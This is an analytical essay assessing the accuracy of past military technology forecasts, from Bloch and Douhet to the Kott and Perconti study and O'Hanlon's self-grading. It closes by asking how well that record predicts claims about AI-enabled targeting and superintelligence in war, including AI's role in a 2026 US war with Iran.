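| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
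| Weapons for targets in the shooter's sight | 0.50 |

The 38 forecasts in the first three rows, which are mostly about information, averaged 0.87. The 43 in the other rows, which are mostly about physical effects, averaged 0.65. If a score of at least half counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were correct, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time. With a stricter cut-off of more than half, the numbers fall to 32 and 27, and the probability rises to 3.5%. The difference is probably real, although some categories are tiny, such as protection, which has only three forecasts.

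### How hard was it to be right?

A forecast counted as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, the system had reached technology readiness level 8 (a complete system that has passed its tests), was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this rule to measure whether the technology would be ready if needed, because whether an army buys and uses a weapon depends on politics and on whether there is a war. The rule is reasonable, but a single successful prototype can make a forecast count as entirely true even if no army ever buys the weapon.

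The study also gives two higher figures. The forecasts were 81% accurate if every statement that scored at least half counts as correct, and 89% accurate if it is enough that researchers have made significant progress in the area and are still investing in it. The 89% figure hardly measures accuracy, because by that standard a 1955 prediction that fusion power stations would be running by 1975 would have counted as correct in 1975, when laboratories were still working on them. Counting only the statements that scored more than half still gives 73% (59 of 81).

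The authors also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "It is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available". A careful forecaster could therefore gain or lose a full point for something described only as possible. O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainty at length, which is one reason the study doesn't compare the five sources with each other.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how hard the 81 statements were to get right. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, which few people in 1999 would have disputed. If a third of the statements were this safe and all of those came true, the other 54 would have averaged about 0.64. Measuring the forecasters' skill would require knowing how an ordinary engineer or a simple extrapolation would have done on the same list, and no one recorded that in the 1990s.

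An average accuracy score can also hide important disagreements between forecasts. The Army After Next papers predicted a ground vehicle made of light materials with much more firepower, mobility and speed than those of the 1990s. O'Hanlon expected tanks to be no lighter than before. The army chose light vehicles for its Future Combat Systems programme, which failed. Kott (2019) says in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that the army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. But the army's own Army After Next project was one of the optimistic sources in his data, and a general could not have used an average accuracy of 76% to decide which forecast to believe.

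The study didn't count false negatives, the important technologies that the forecasts missed. Kott and Perconti say this may be a far more serious limitation than the grading problems, and that failing to foresee an enemy's weapon can be catastrophic. The average accuracy of 76% implies that about 62 of the 81 predicted technologies appeared. If another 40 important ones appeared that none of the five sources had mentioned, the accuracy would still be 76%, but the forecasters would have foreseen only 62 of 102, or 61%. Nobody knows how many they actually missed. The list does include armed drone swarms and palm-sized drones for front-line troops, which is impressive. But none of the 81 statements, as worded in the study, mentions price, and low prices allowed Russia and Ukraine to use small drones by the million.

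The study concludes that forecasts are accurate enough to guide long-term military research. That conclusion calls for some caution, because the authors and all ten graders worked for the US Army, and such research was the laboratory's business. The study prints the whole list, so a panel with no connection to the army could easily repeat the grading.

In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". That qualification matters more than the number. Kott and Perconti recommend that NATO use such forecasts in managing its research.

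### O'Hanlon grades his own work

O'Hanlon's book supplied more of the 81 statements than any other source, so his own assessment of it is not entirely independent evidence. But he used a different grading method and graded different predictions, which were the book's ratings of how fast each of 29 technologies would advance between 2000 and 2020. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to a couple of tens of percent in qualities such as speed or range, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that armed forces would be able to do important things they could not previously attempt. He based the ratings on basic physics, the engineering literature and conversations with experts, including some at the main American weapons laboratories.

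O'Hanlon, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, rated the same technologies again in 2018, according to what had actually happened. This table compares the two sets of ratings:

| Prediction in 2000 | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High (8) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
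| All 29 | 24 | 2 | 3 |

He kept 19 of his 29 ratings, so he was right about 66% of the technologies, and he gave himself an A-minus. He changed all eight of his "high" ratings. He lowered seven to moderate: three kinds of weapon (biological, nonlethal and radio-frequency), communication by laser and by radio, and the sensors that detect chemical and biological agents, which he rated separately. He raised the eighth, robotics, to revolutionary. The other two changes raised radar and missiles from moderate to high.

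Rating every technology "moderate" would have matched 24 of the 29 final ratings, or 83%, compared with O'Hanlon's 66%. The comparison is a little unfair to O'Hanlon, because all ten of his errors were by one step and he correctly rated computer hardware and software as revolutionary. The all-"moderate" forecast would have missed all three revolutions by two steps each, and those are what a defence ministry most needs to know about. Across the 29 ratings, O'Hanlon identified the extremes well but had trouble telling "high" from "moderate".

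O'Hanlon's seven downgrades fit a common view that people expect too much of new weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists several causes, including the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a project will take), the American military's "can-do" culture and programme managers who exaggerate to get money. The last two don't apply very well to O'Hanlon, an outside analyst arguing against the enthusiasts, so it seems that even a sceptic can be too hopeful about technologies that are doing well in the laboratory.

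His grading was also subjective, as he admits, and a different grader could easily have changed several of the ratings. He reports that infrared detectors became up to 100 times as sensitive in twenty years, measured by number of pixels, but he left optical and infrared sensors at "moderate" because no improvement lets infrared light pass through water or metal. He raised missiles to "high", noting that the newest air-to-air missiles could reach 200 miles, compared with more than 100 for a missile of the 1970s. Modern fighter engines had about twice the thrust of the previous generation's, but he left them at "moderate".

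O'Hanlon names two failures. He underestimated robotics, especially drones, and he did not foresee how vulnerable computers would make the armed forces. He thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. His table does not count this false negative, because cyber vulnerability wasn't one of the 29 technologies and his ratings for computer hardware and software were correct.

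He attributes both failures to examining technologies one at a time. Drones improved because small, cheap computers could go into many kinds of machine, and because the wars after 2001 gave the American military urgent reasons to experiment. The armed forces built computers into everything without much thought for how an enemy might exploit them. In both cases he had judged the components fairly well, but not how organisations would combine and use them.

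He wrote in 2018 that drones had changed a great deal, but mostly in "niche areas" of military operations. Azerbaijan's campaign came two years later, followed by the mass use of small drones in Ukraine. His forecast ran only to 2020, so these events don't make it wrong, but anyone grading it today would probably treat robotics as a more serious miss.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list. They gave about 45% of the forecasts a passing grade. The forecasts they rated highest included cheap, high-capacity communications and the widespread use of computers in business. They gave the lowest ratings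 to human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes the scoring rule. Each expert graded a forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one. A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it had not happened yet. A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or lower, so it could fail even when most of the experts thought it had come true. If seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for example, its average would be 2.125. Kott and Perconti would probably have passed such a forecast, because they went with the prevailing opinion.

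The wording of a forecast also affects its score. Kahn and Wiener said missile defence would be cheap and reasonably effective. One of the 81 statements about 2020 is that a system will provide defence against shorter-range missiles. It doesn't specify the cost or how many missiles the system would stop, so the American Patriot and THAAD systems are enough to make it true.

Albright also sorted the 100 forecasts into nine fields, including defence. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. He suggested that computing power was already improving steadily and getting cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend an existing trend.

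Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers whether they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would appear. They also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds he reads as anywhere from 17% to 83%, so they must have considered the main list more likely than that. If they did expect 90 to 95 of the innovations to appear, they were far too confident, which is a separate fault from being wrong. Being right about 45% of bold predictions might be a good result for a forecaster who expected that rate.

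### From 14% to 80%

The lowest figure comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which graded forecasts that gave a year for some event. A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the predicted year, with a margin on either side of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, an event forecast in 2000 for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026. Of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39% succeeded, compared with only 14% of those for eleven years or more. Longer forecasts had a wider margin, so a stricter test can't explain their lower success rate.

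| Study | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, forecasts of 11 years or more | The event happened within 30% of the predicted interval | 14% |
| Albright, all 100 forecasts | The experts' average grade was at least "good, and has come true" | About 45% |
| Albright, computers and communications only | The same | About 80% |
| O'Hanlon | His rating in 2018 matched his rating in 2000 | 66% |
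| Kott and Perconti | The system existed by 2020 in at least one country, with partial credit | 76% |
| Kott and Perconti, loosest measure | Research in the area was active and promising | 89% |

The 76% and the 14% measure different things, although Kott and Perconti compare them and say that their 76% is far higher. One of O'Hanlon's forecasts, as Kott and Perconti worded it, was that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks targets for guided weapons. American Predator drones were carrying them by 2001. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success if the technology existed by 2020. The same forecast would fail under the 30% rule, because the event came at least thirteen years too early.

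This fits another result from Fye and colleagues, who found that forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at getting the date right. A rule that counts only whether something exists by a certain year therefore scores experts on what they do better. The study also found that forecasts were as likely to place events too late as too early, which is evidence that forecasters are not always too optimistic, at least about dates.

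Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data. Albright found much the same for computers and information technology, as did Kott and Perconti. This is probably the most reliable finding in these studies, since it appears under three different scoring rules and in forecasts from several decades. A study with many forecasts about computers will therefore report a higher average than one with many about vehicles or weapons. However, none of the studies rules out that information technology forecasts were easier or more loosely worded.

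In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that could show whether Open Philanthropy should rely on long-range forecasts when deciding what to fund. He concluded that it is hard to learn much from any of them, including the ones in the table. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how often a forecast had to be right. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, had little reason to expect that anybody would check, and left nothing to compare their results with. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a new study from Bryce Space and Technology, the company that had produced the work by Fye and colleagues and had first developed its method for the Pentagon, but Muehlhauser found those results hard to learn from too.

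Forecasts can occasionally be compared with a simple method, such as tossing a coin. Kott and Perconti support their own result by citing a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, in which forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to show how much.

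People who look at similar evidence can reach opposite conclusions. *The track record of futurists seems fine* reviews predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and takes a fairly favourable view. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises a detailed reply arguing that futurists' record is "overall quite bad".

### Capability and its effect on war

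Nearly all of these scores are for capability forecasts. Kott and Perconti also found many predictions about how armies would fight in 2020, and thought a lot of them remarkably good, but didn't grade them because that would have made the study much larger. They deliberately stopped at readiness level 8, since level 9 requires a system to have succeeded on real missions. O'Hanlon came closer to a battlefield forecast by asking what armed forces would be able to do with each technology, but his ratings don't cover who would win or how long wars would last.

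The psychologist Philip Tetlock has scored political forecasts, including some about defence spending and whether a country would deploy nuclear or biological weapons. Most of the early published results covered only the next few years. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), experts did better than chance, but struggled to beat people from other fields, or simple extrapolation on questions such as whether a leader would lose office. But these questions were about countries, not about whether a new weapon would change what governments did.

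A high score for forecasting what a technology can do therefore doesn't show that forecasts of its performance in battle are accurate. One of the 81 statements is that a commander will be able to see every enemy platform on a screen and click on it for details. That forecast could have earned full marks if a system did this in a test, even if the system missed half of the enemy's positions in battle, as American sensors did in Afghanistan in 2002.

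## What separated the accurate predictions from the failed ones?

The researchers who graded long lists of forecasts looked almost entirely at whether a technology would exist. For forecasts about battles, victory and peace, there is little to go on except individual cases. This table puts the best-known ones together:

| Technology | Forecast | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial firepower | Armies dig in and cannot cross the ground between them (Bloch) | Battlefield | Right in the west |
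| Industrial firepower | War becomes suicidal, so states stop starting wars (Bloch) | Political | Wrong |
| Submarines | They sink merchant ships regardless of the law (Conan Doyle) | Battlefield | Right |
| Submarines | They make Britain accept peace in about five weeks (Conan Doyle) | Outcome | Wrong |
| Tanks | They drive past the front and paralyse headquarters (Fuller, Liddell Hart) | Battlefield | Right |
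| Tanks | Small wars disappear and great ones become rarer (Fuller) | Political | Wrong |
| Bombers | They make the battleship obsolete (Mitchell) | Battlefield | Right |
| Bombers | They kill 600,000 people in Britain in sixty days (British planners) | Battlefield | Wrong |
| Bombers | Civilians force their government to give in within days (Douhet) | Outcome | Wrong |
| Poison gas | Armies use it more than in the last war (British review of 1939) | Battlefield | Wrong |
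| Nuclear weapons | No adequate defence is likely (Brodie) | Battlefield | Right so far |
| Nuclear weapons | Near-certain retaliation strongly inhibits aggression (Brodie) | Political | Right so far, cause disputed |
| Precision weapons | Forces that gather for an attack become easy to find and hit (Soviet officers) | Battlefield | Right |
| Precision weapons | Strikes at the enemy's "jugular" bring results fairly quickly (Krepinevich) | Outcome | Mostly wrong |
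| Cyberattack | Knowledge decides wars, and mass and mobility do not (Arquilla and Ronfeldt) | Outcome | Wrong |
| Drones | Armies use huge numbers of cheap explosive drones (the 2020 list) | Battlefield | Right, and early |
| Drones | They favour attackers (commentators after Nagorno-Karabakh) | Battlefield | Wrong so far |

Seven of the ten battlefield forecasts were right, compared with none of the four outcome forecasts and one of the three political ones. Bloch, Conan Doyle and Fuller each correctly predicted how the fighting would go but were wrong about what it would lead to. Each knew just as much about the weapon when making both predictions, so ignorance of the technology can't be the main reason the second one failed.

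### Forgetting that the enemy will respond

Many failed forecasts assumed that the enemy would not counter the new weapon. Douhet thought that neither fighters nor guns could stop a bomber fleet, but German defenses inflicted heavy losses on American bombers over Schweinfurt. In *Back in the Trenches*, Biddle (2023) argues that countermeasures on both sides have also reduced the net effect of new weapons in Ukraine.

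But some people who considered countermeasures still made mistakes. In 1945 Admiral Nimitz wrongly reassured Americans that a defence had always been found against new weapons. Haldane understood gas masks better than almost anyone, yet he expected mustard gas to clear the way for tanks.

A forecaster needs to estimate how much the countermeasure will reduce the weapon's effect. Russian jamming cut the hit rate of the Excalibur shell by a factor of about 12, which made such an expensive weapon no longer worth using. Jamming, bad weather and other problems reduce the hits from Ukraine's small drones by a factor of 2.5 to 5, which an army can accept because each drone is so cheap.

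### The hope of a quick first blow

Douhet and the British planners of the 1930s assumed that enough physical damage would break people's will to fight. In *The Future of War: A History* (2017), which reviews about 150 years of predictions, the British strategist Lawrence Freedman treats this assumption as part of an older and wider hope. He finds that people have repeatedly expected a hard enough first blow to end a war before the enemy could recover.

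Military planners took Prussia's victory over France at Sedan in 1870 as their model. According to The Economist's *Optimism has made wars likelier and bloodier*, they admired the battle but paid little attention to the trouble Prussia had afterwards with a population that did not accept the result. In *Predicting War*, Neiberg (2018) lists three later attempts to repeat that success: Germany's attack in the west in 1914, its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. All three began well but failed to win the war because civilians endured more than the attackers expected, allies joined in and industrial economies kept going.

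Schake, in *Book Review Roundtable*, takes Freedman's essential lesson to be that the longer a war lasts, the more it depends on things other than armed force. This helps to explain why forecasts of who will win do so badly. Someone who compares the two sides' weapons may be able to predict the first few weeks, but the winner often depends on what happens after that.

*Iran and the Forever War Trap* (Freedman, 2026) applies the argument to this year's war. American commanders reported striking 13,000 targets and destroying 80% of Iran's air defences. But Iran had planned who would succeed its leaders, and its commanders had orders to fire on the Gulf states and make the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for shipping. Freedman thinks any leader offered a plan for an easy victory should ask those proposing it what happens if they are wrong.

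Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, two advisers to the Pentagon's technology office, disagree with Freedman in the same roundtable. They say the attackers in his examples did not have better technology than their enemies, and that countries that did have it won decisively, as the United States did in 1991. They attribute the American stalemates in Korea and Vietnam to political leaders who would not use everything they had. This makes their claim very hard to disprove, since almost any failure could be blamed on restraint.

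A better objection is that quick first blows sometimes work. Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940, and Israel won in six days in 1967. The Dutch army surrendered within hours of the bombing of Rotterdam, the clearest case of damage breaking resistance. But in all three, the attacker also had troops on the ground who could take what it wanted. Freedman accepts that the American raid on Caracas in January 2026 succeeded, but it also used soldiers and had a limited aim. Bombing without an invasion has a weaker record, and even NATO's success over Kosovo came slowly.

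### Learning from a few early uses

The British estimate of casualties per ton of bombs came from sixteen night raids and was far too high. Enthusiasm for drones after 2020 also rested heavily on one short war.

Yet Brodie did much better with only two atomic bombings to learn from. The American general Donn Starry also did much better. He toured the battlefields of the Yom Kippur War in January 1974, when many people thought that missiles had made the tank obsolete. War on the Rocks' *Note to Futurists* says he concluded that weapons had become far more lethal but that the tank was still the dominant weapon on land. His conclusion held for decades, even though he based it on a single war of less than three weeks.

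The accurate predictions may have depended less on exact numbers. The British planners multiplied their casualty rate by 36,000 tons, so any error in the rate made the final figure wrong by the same proportion. Brodie's argument would have held even if the bomb had been half as destructive as he thought, because a few more bombs would still have destroyed a city.

The historian Conrad Crane, who tells Starry's story in *Note to Futurists*, has a working hypothesis that no prediction about war is useful for more than 20 years. This is a sensible rule for an army choosing equipment, but Brodie's main argument has lasted 80 years.

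### Assuming that only one side will have the weapon

In 1879 a British force with four Gatling guns beat the Zulu army at Ulundi. Hundley describes it as one of the first battles in which machine guns played a decisive role. A European officer who generalised from such colonial victories would have expected machine guns to help attackers. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses the machine gun to show that a weapon's effect depends heavily on who has it. Machine guns helped attackers when only one side had them, but when both sides had them, they and barbed wire helped produce the trench stalemate.

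However, even a short monopoly can decide a war. Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, looks at military revolutions since the fourteenth century and finds no prolonged monopolies in the last two hundred years. For example, Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship meant to make all others obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had partly caught up by 1910. But he calls even brief monopolies "real and often decisive in war". The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States took a few years to learn Germany's way of using tanks, but France was defeated before it could do so.

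A forecaster therefore has to judge how quickly rivals can copy a weapon. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory is an attempt to do this using two kinds of cost:

- The financial cost is the price of each unit, and it also matters whether the technology has commercial uses. Companies spread railways around the world because they made money from them, but nobody had a commercial reason to spread stealth aircraft.
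- The organisational cost is how far a force must change to use the weapon well. It is high if the weapon changes what the force thinks its main job is, or threatens the officers with the most prestige.

Expensive weapons tend to favour rich states, but weapons that require a lot of organisational change can handicap the leading power, which has the most invested in the old way of fighting. Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy, the best in the world with battleships, saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch aircraft to spot for its guns. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a moving airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers well and failed.

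The theory fits small drones, which are cheap, use commercial parts and have spread very quickly. It fits nuclear weapons less well, because many of the countries that could have built a bomb did not want one.

An organisation's flexibility is also hard to measure before it has been tested. When Horowitz studied which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing, he used a group's age as the measure. His critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange argue that its size would be a better measure. If researchers can't agree on a measure in advance, they can too easily call the winners flexible afterwards.

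### Judging the weapon on its own

Krepinevich defines a military revolution by four elements: technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation. For Germany in 1940, these were roughly the engine and radio, the tank that carried them, the plan for a deep thrust, and the panzer division. He considers each element necessary but none sufficient on its own.

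If he is right, anyone who looks only at the technology will usually expect the change too soon. Cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers in the early fourteenth century, but almost a hundred years passed before they regularly forced cities to surrender. The change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about fifty years.

Krepinevich thought the Gulf War was an early glimpse of a revolution, much as the tank attack at Cambrai had been in 1917. He did not think the weapons alone had made the war revolutionary, because the United States had dropped about as many laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in 1972 as on Iraq in 1991.

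The atomic bomb is an exception because it needed no new kind of army. An existing type of bomber dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. The missile submarines and rocket forces that Krepinevich counts as the bomb's organisational side came years later. Conan Doyle was also right about what the submarine would do to merchant ships, though he considered it more or less by itself.

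Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) puts even more weight on how armies fight. He argues that since about 1900, firepower has been deadly enough to destroy large groups of soldiers who move in the open. By 1918, armies had learned to cope with this by using methods he calls the modern system. Small units spread out, hide, use the ground for cover, and move while other weapons keep the enemy from firing back. Commanders hold defences in depth, keep reserves, and concentrate forces at a few chosen points.

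An army that does all this well loses much less to new weapons than one that does not, which would explain the widening gap between skilled and unskilled armies that Biddle had described after the Gulf War. He says that political scientists' usual measures of military strength, which mostly count people, money and equipment, predict the winners of real wars no better than a coin toss.

Biddle doesn't think skill decides everything. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006) notes that he accepts that numbers or technology can sometimes be overwhelming, and that he thought the coalition would probably have won in 1991 however the two sides had fought. This fits his earlier work on that war. Better technology may have guaranteed the victory, while Iraqi mistakes explain why so few coalition troops died.

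Biddle's theory accounts well for the failed forecasts that tanks, missiles and drones would overwhelm any opposition. It is less useful for making forecasts, because the forecaster has to know beforehand which armies have mastered these methods. In 1940 even most German planners expected a long war in the west. The theory also covers only armies fighting over territory. According to Greenwood's *What Military Revolution?*, Biddle lists the atom bomb among six inventions whose effect on war people overestimated. That judgement is fair to the US Army officers who reorganised their divisions for atomic battlefields, but not to Brodie.

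### Forecasters who wanted something

Most of these forecasters had a cause or interest to promote. Douhet and Mitchell wanted powerful air forces, Bloch wanted peace, and Panetta wanted Congress to pass a bill. *Signs of a Revolution*, a mid-1990s editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, predicted that America's advantage in combat would come mostly from systems in air and space. In 2002 Andrew Marshall wrote in a foreword to Krepinevich's study that it had "held up well over time", but his office had produced the study.

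Freedman thinks advocacy is one of the main reasons forecasts fail. According to Neiberg, Freedman suspects that novelists may do better than specialists, partly because they don't have to recommend a policy. The examples of Wells and Conan Doyle give this some support, although Conan Doyle was campaigning for a Channel tunnel.

Forecasters with a stake in the outcome were sometimes right, as Bloch was about the trenches and Mitchell was about the battleship. O'Hanlon, an outside analyst with no weapon to promote, underestimated drones. Knowing what forecasters want is more useful for guessing which way they will be wrong than whether they will be wrong. For example, airmen overrated the bomber, while many naval officers underrated it.

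### Why nuclear weapons are the exception

Brodie's is the only political forecast in the table that has held up so far, mainly because destructive power increased far more than any defence could offset.

On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiaries. Five months later a single bomber killed a similar number in Hiroshima. By this rough comparison, a defence would have had to stop about 279 of every 280 atomic bombers, or 99.6%, to reduce their average damage to that of an unopposed ordinary bomber. On their best day against the flying bombs, Brodie's example, Britain's defences stopped 96%. At that rate an atomic bomber would still have been about eleven times as destructive, on average, as the ordinary one.

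The hydrogen bomb then made the defender's task much harder. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with its power raised to two-thirds, so a device 500 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb flattens about 60 times the area.

The countermeasures that spoiled other forecasts were modest by comparison. A twelvefold drop in effectiveness was enough to ruin the Excalibur shell, but it would have made little difference to nuclear weapons.

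The only effective response was the threat of retaliation. Freedman finds the hope of a decisive first blow behind many wars, but a government that expects to lose its own cities has little reason for that hope. He is sceptical about most predictions, but The Economist reports that he expects nuclear deterrence to keep war between major powers unlikely.

People could also see the atomic bomb's effect in advance. Krepinevich writes in *Cavalry to Computer* that the change was so radical that it convinced nearly all observers. Generals could argue about the machine gun until 1914 and about tanks until 1940, but Hiroshima had already shown what the bomb did to a city. Russell and Snow were still badly wrong about how governments would behave.

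### How much can nine technologies prove?

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than they appear in the table. If the kind of forecast made no difference, battlefield forecasts would beat the other two kinds by this much about 4% of the time. That figure assumes the 17 forecasts are independent, but many share a technology or an author. It also depends on some debatable judgements about which forecasts were right. It rises to 16% if Bloch's forecast about trenches is counted as wrong because the eastern front stayed more mobile, and Mitchell's forecast is counted as wrong because the battleship survived for another twenty years.

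The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Chamberlain's *State, Society, and War* criticises the usual way of studying military revolutions, which is to define them and then list the ones that happened, because it selects cases by their outcome. The table has a similar fault. It contains forecasts that people still remember, usually because they were strikingly right or wrong. Most of the forecasters were also British or American, and critics have made the same complaint about those in Freedman's book.

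With only nine technologies, many explanations will fit. Suppose a historian gives each technology a single verdict of right or wrong, then compares the verdicts with a yes-or-no trait that has nothing to do with accuracy, such as whether the weapon flies. By luck alone, the trait would match at least eight of the nine verdicts, or contradict at least eight, about 4% of the time. A historian who tried thirty such traits should expect roughly one of them to seem to explain which predictions were accurate.

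Some things do recur from war to war, so Schake is too pessimistic in making the stronger argument that every war between states is unique and the sample size can never be greater than one. Opponents looked for countermeasures to every weapon in the table, and most rivals who wanted a useful weapon and could afford it eventually got it. But nobody chose these explanations before seeing the results, so they can only be tested fairly on forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown.

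## What is predicted about AI and war, and does the earlier record apply?

People now make all four kinds of forecast about AI, and they often shift from one kind to another. For example, they may start by claiming that software can find targets quickly, and soon claim that the side with the software will win.

### From faster targeting to world dominance

The most modest predictions are capability forecasts about targeting and command. American officers and contractors say that AI can search drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages, suggest targets and match each one to a weapon much faster than people can. An outcome forecast reported by Al-Monitor (2026) is bolder. A speaker at an event run by Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's main targeting software, said that cutting the time between finding and hitting a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

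Others expect a great deal from autonomous weapons, which attack with little or no human control. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on an "autonomous and robotic revolution" that would affect equipment, doctrine and organisation. He also predicts that cheap, mass-produced robots could defeat expensive older weapons.

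The most ambitious predictions are about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will produce a century's worth of military technology in less than ten years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly. He expects the leading country to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can fire them.

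Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe two levels of advantage that AI could give a country. At the lower level, the country could overpower its rivals with new cyberweapons or drones, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst outcomes. At the higher level, it could stop them from retaliating at all. This would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the country could prevail over all its rivals whatever they did. They also predict that rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain such an advantage, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

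*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, lists sudden "wonder weapons" among the things governments should prepare for, but it does not predict that they will appear.

| Claim | Kind | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps find targets and plan strikes much faster | Capability | Has happened |
| Striking faster makes an enemy obsolete (speaker at Palantir's event) | Outcome | Wrong in Iran so far |
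| Cheap autonomous weapons defeat expensive older ones (Hegseth) | Battlefield | Cheap drones often do, but people still pilot most of them |
| AI finds submarines and mobile missiles (Aschenbrenner) | Capability | No public evidence that it can do this reliably |
| AI produces a century of military technology in under ten years (Aschenbrenner) | Capability | Untested |
| A short lead brings complete dominance (Aschenbrenner) | Outcome | Untested |
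| Rivals sabotage a country that seeks such a lead (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Political | Untested |

### AI in the war with Iran

The American armed forces used AI on a very large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software they relied on. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, partly because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The current system puts data from many sources (179 in 2024) on one map and draws a box around each possible target. An officer chooses a target, compares the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, let officers ask questions in plain English.

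Much of the labour saved is clerical. Drew Cukor, a retired marine colonel and Maven's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, but even if real fighting required five times as many people, the cell would still be 95% smaller than the one in 2003.

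American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Planners had presumably chosen many of these in advance, so the following weeks are a better test of speed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, told reporters that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions. But according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it was unclear exactly how American forces were using AI. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of those targets American forces would have hit without it.

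Israel made similar claims about its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025. The Jerusalem Post credits systems that combined data from satellites, aircraft and hacking without continuous human intervention, though its account is rather promotional.

The capability forecast was right, but faster targeting did not bring victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July, Cooper was telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. In late November, months after the April ceasefire, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. One could reasonably defend Maven by saying that no targeting system could have made up for the lack of an invasion or a clear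 aim, but that would mean slow targeting was not what had kept earlier bombing campaigns from winning wars.

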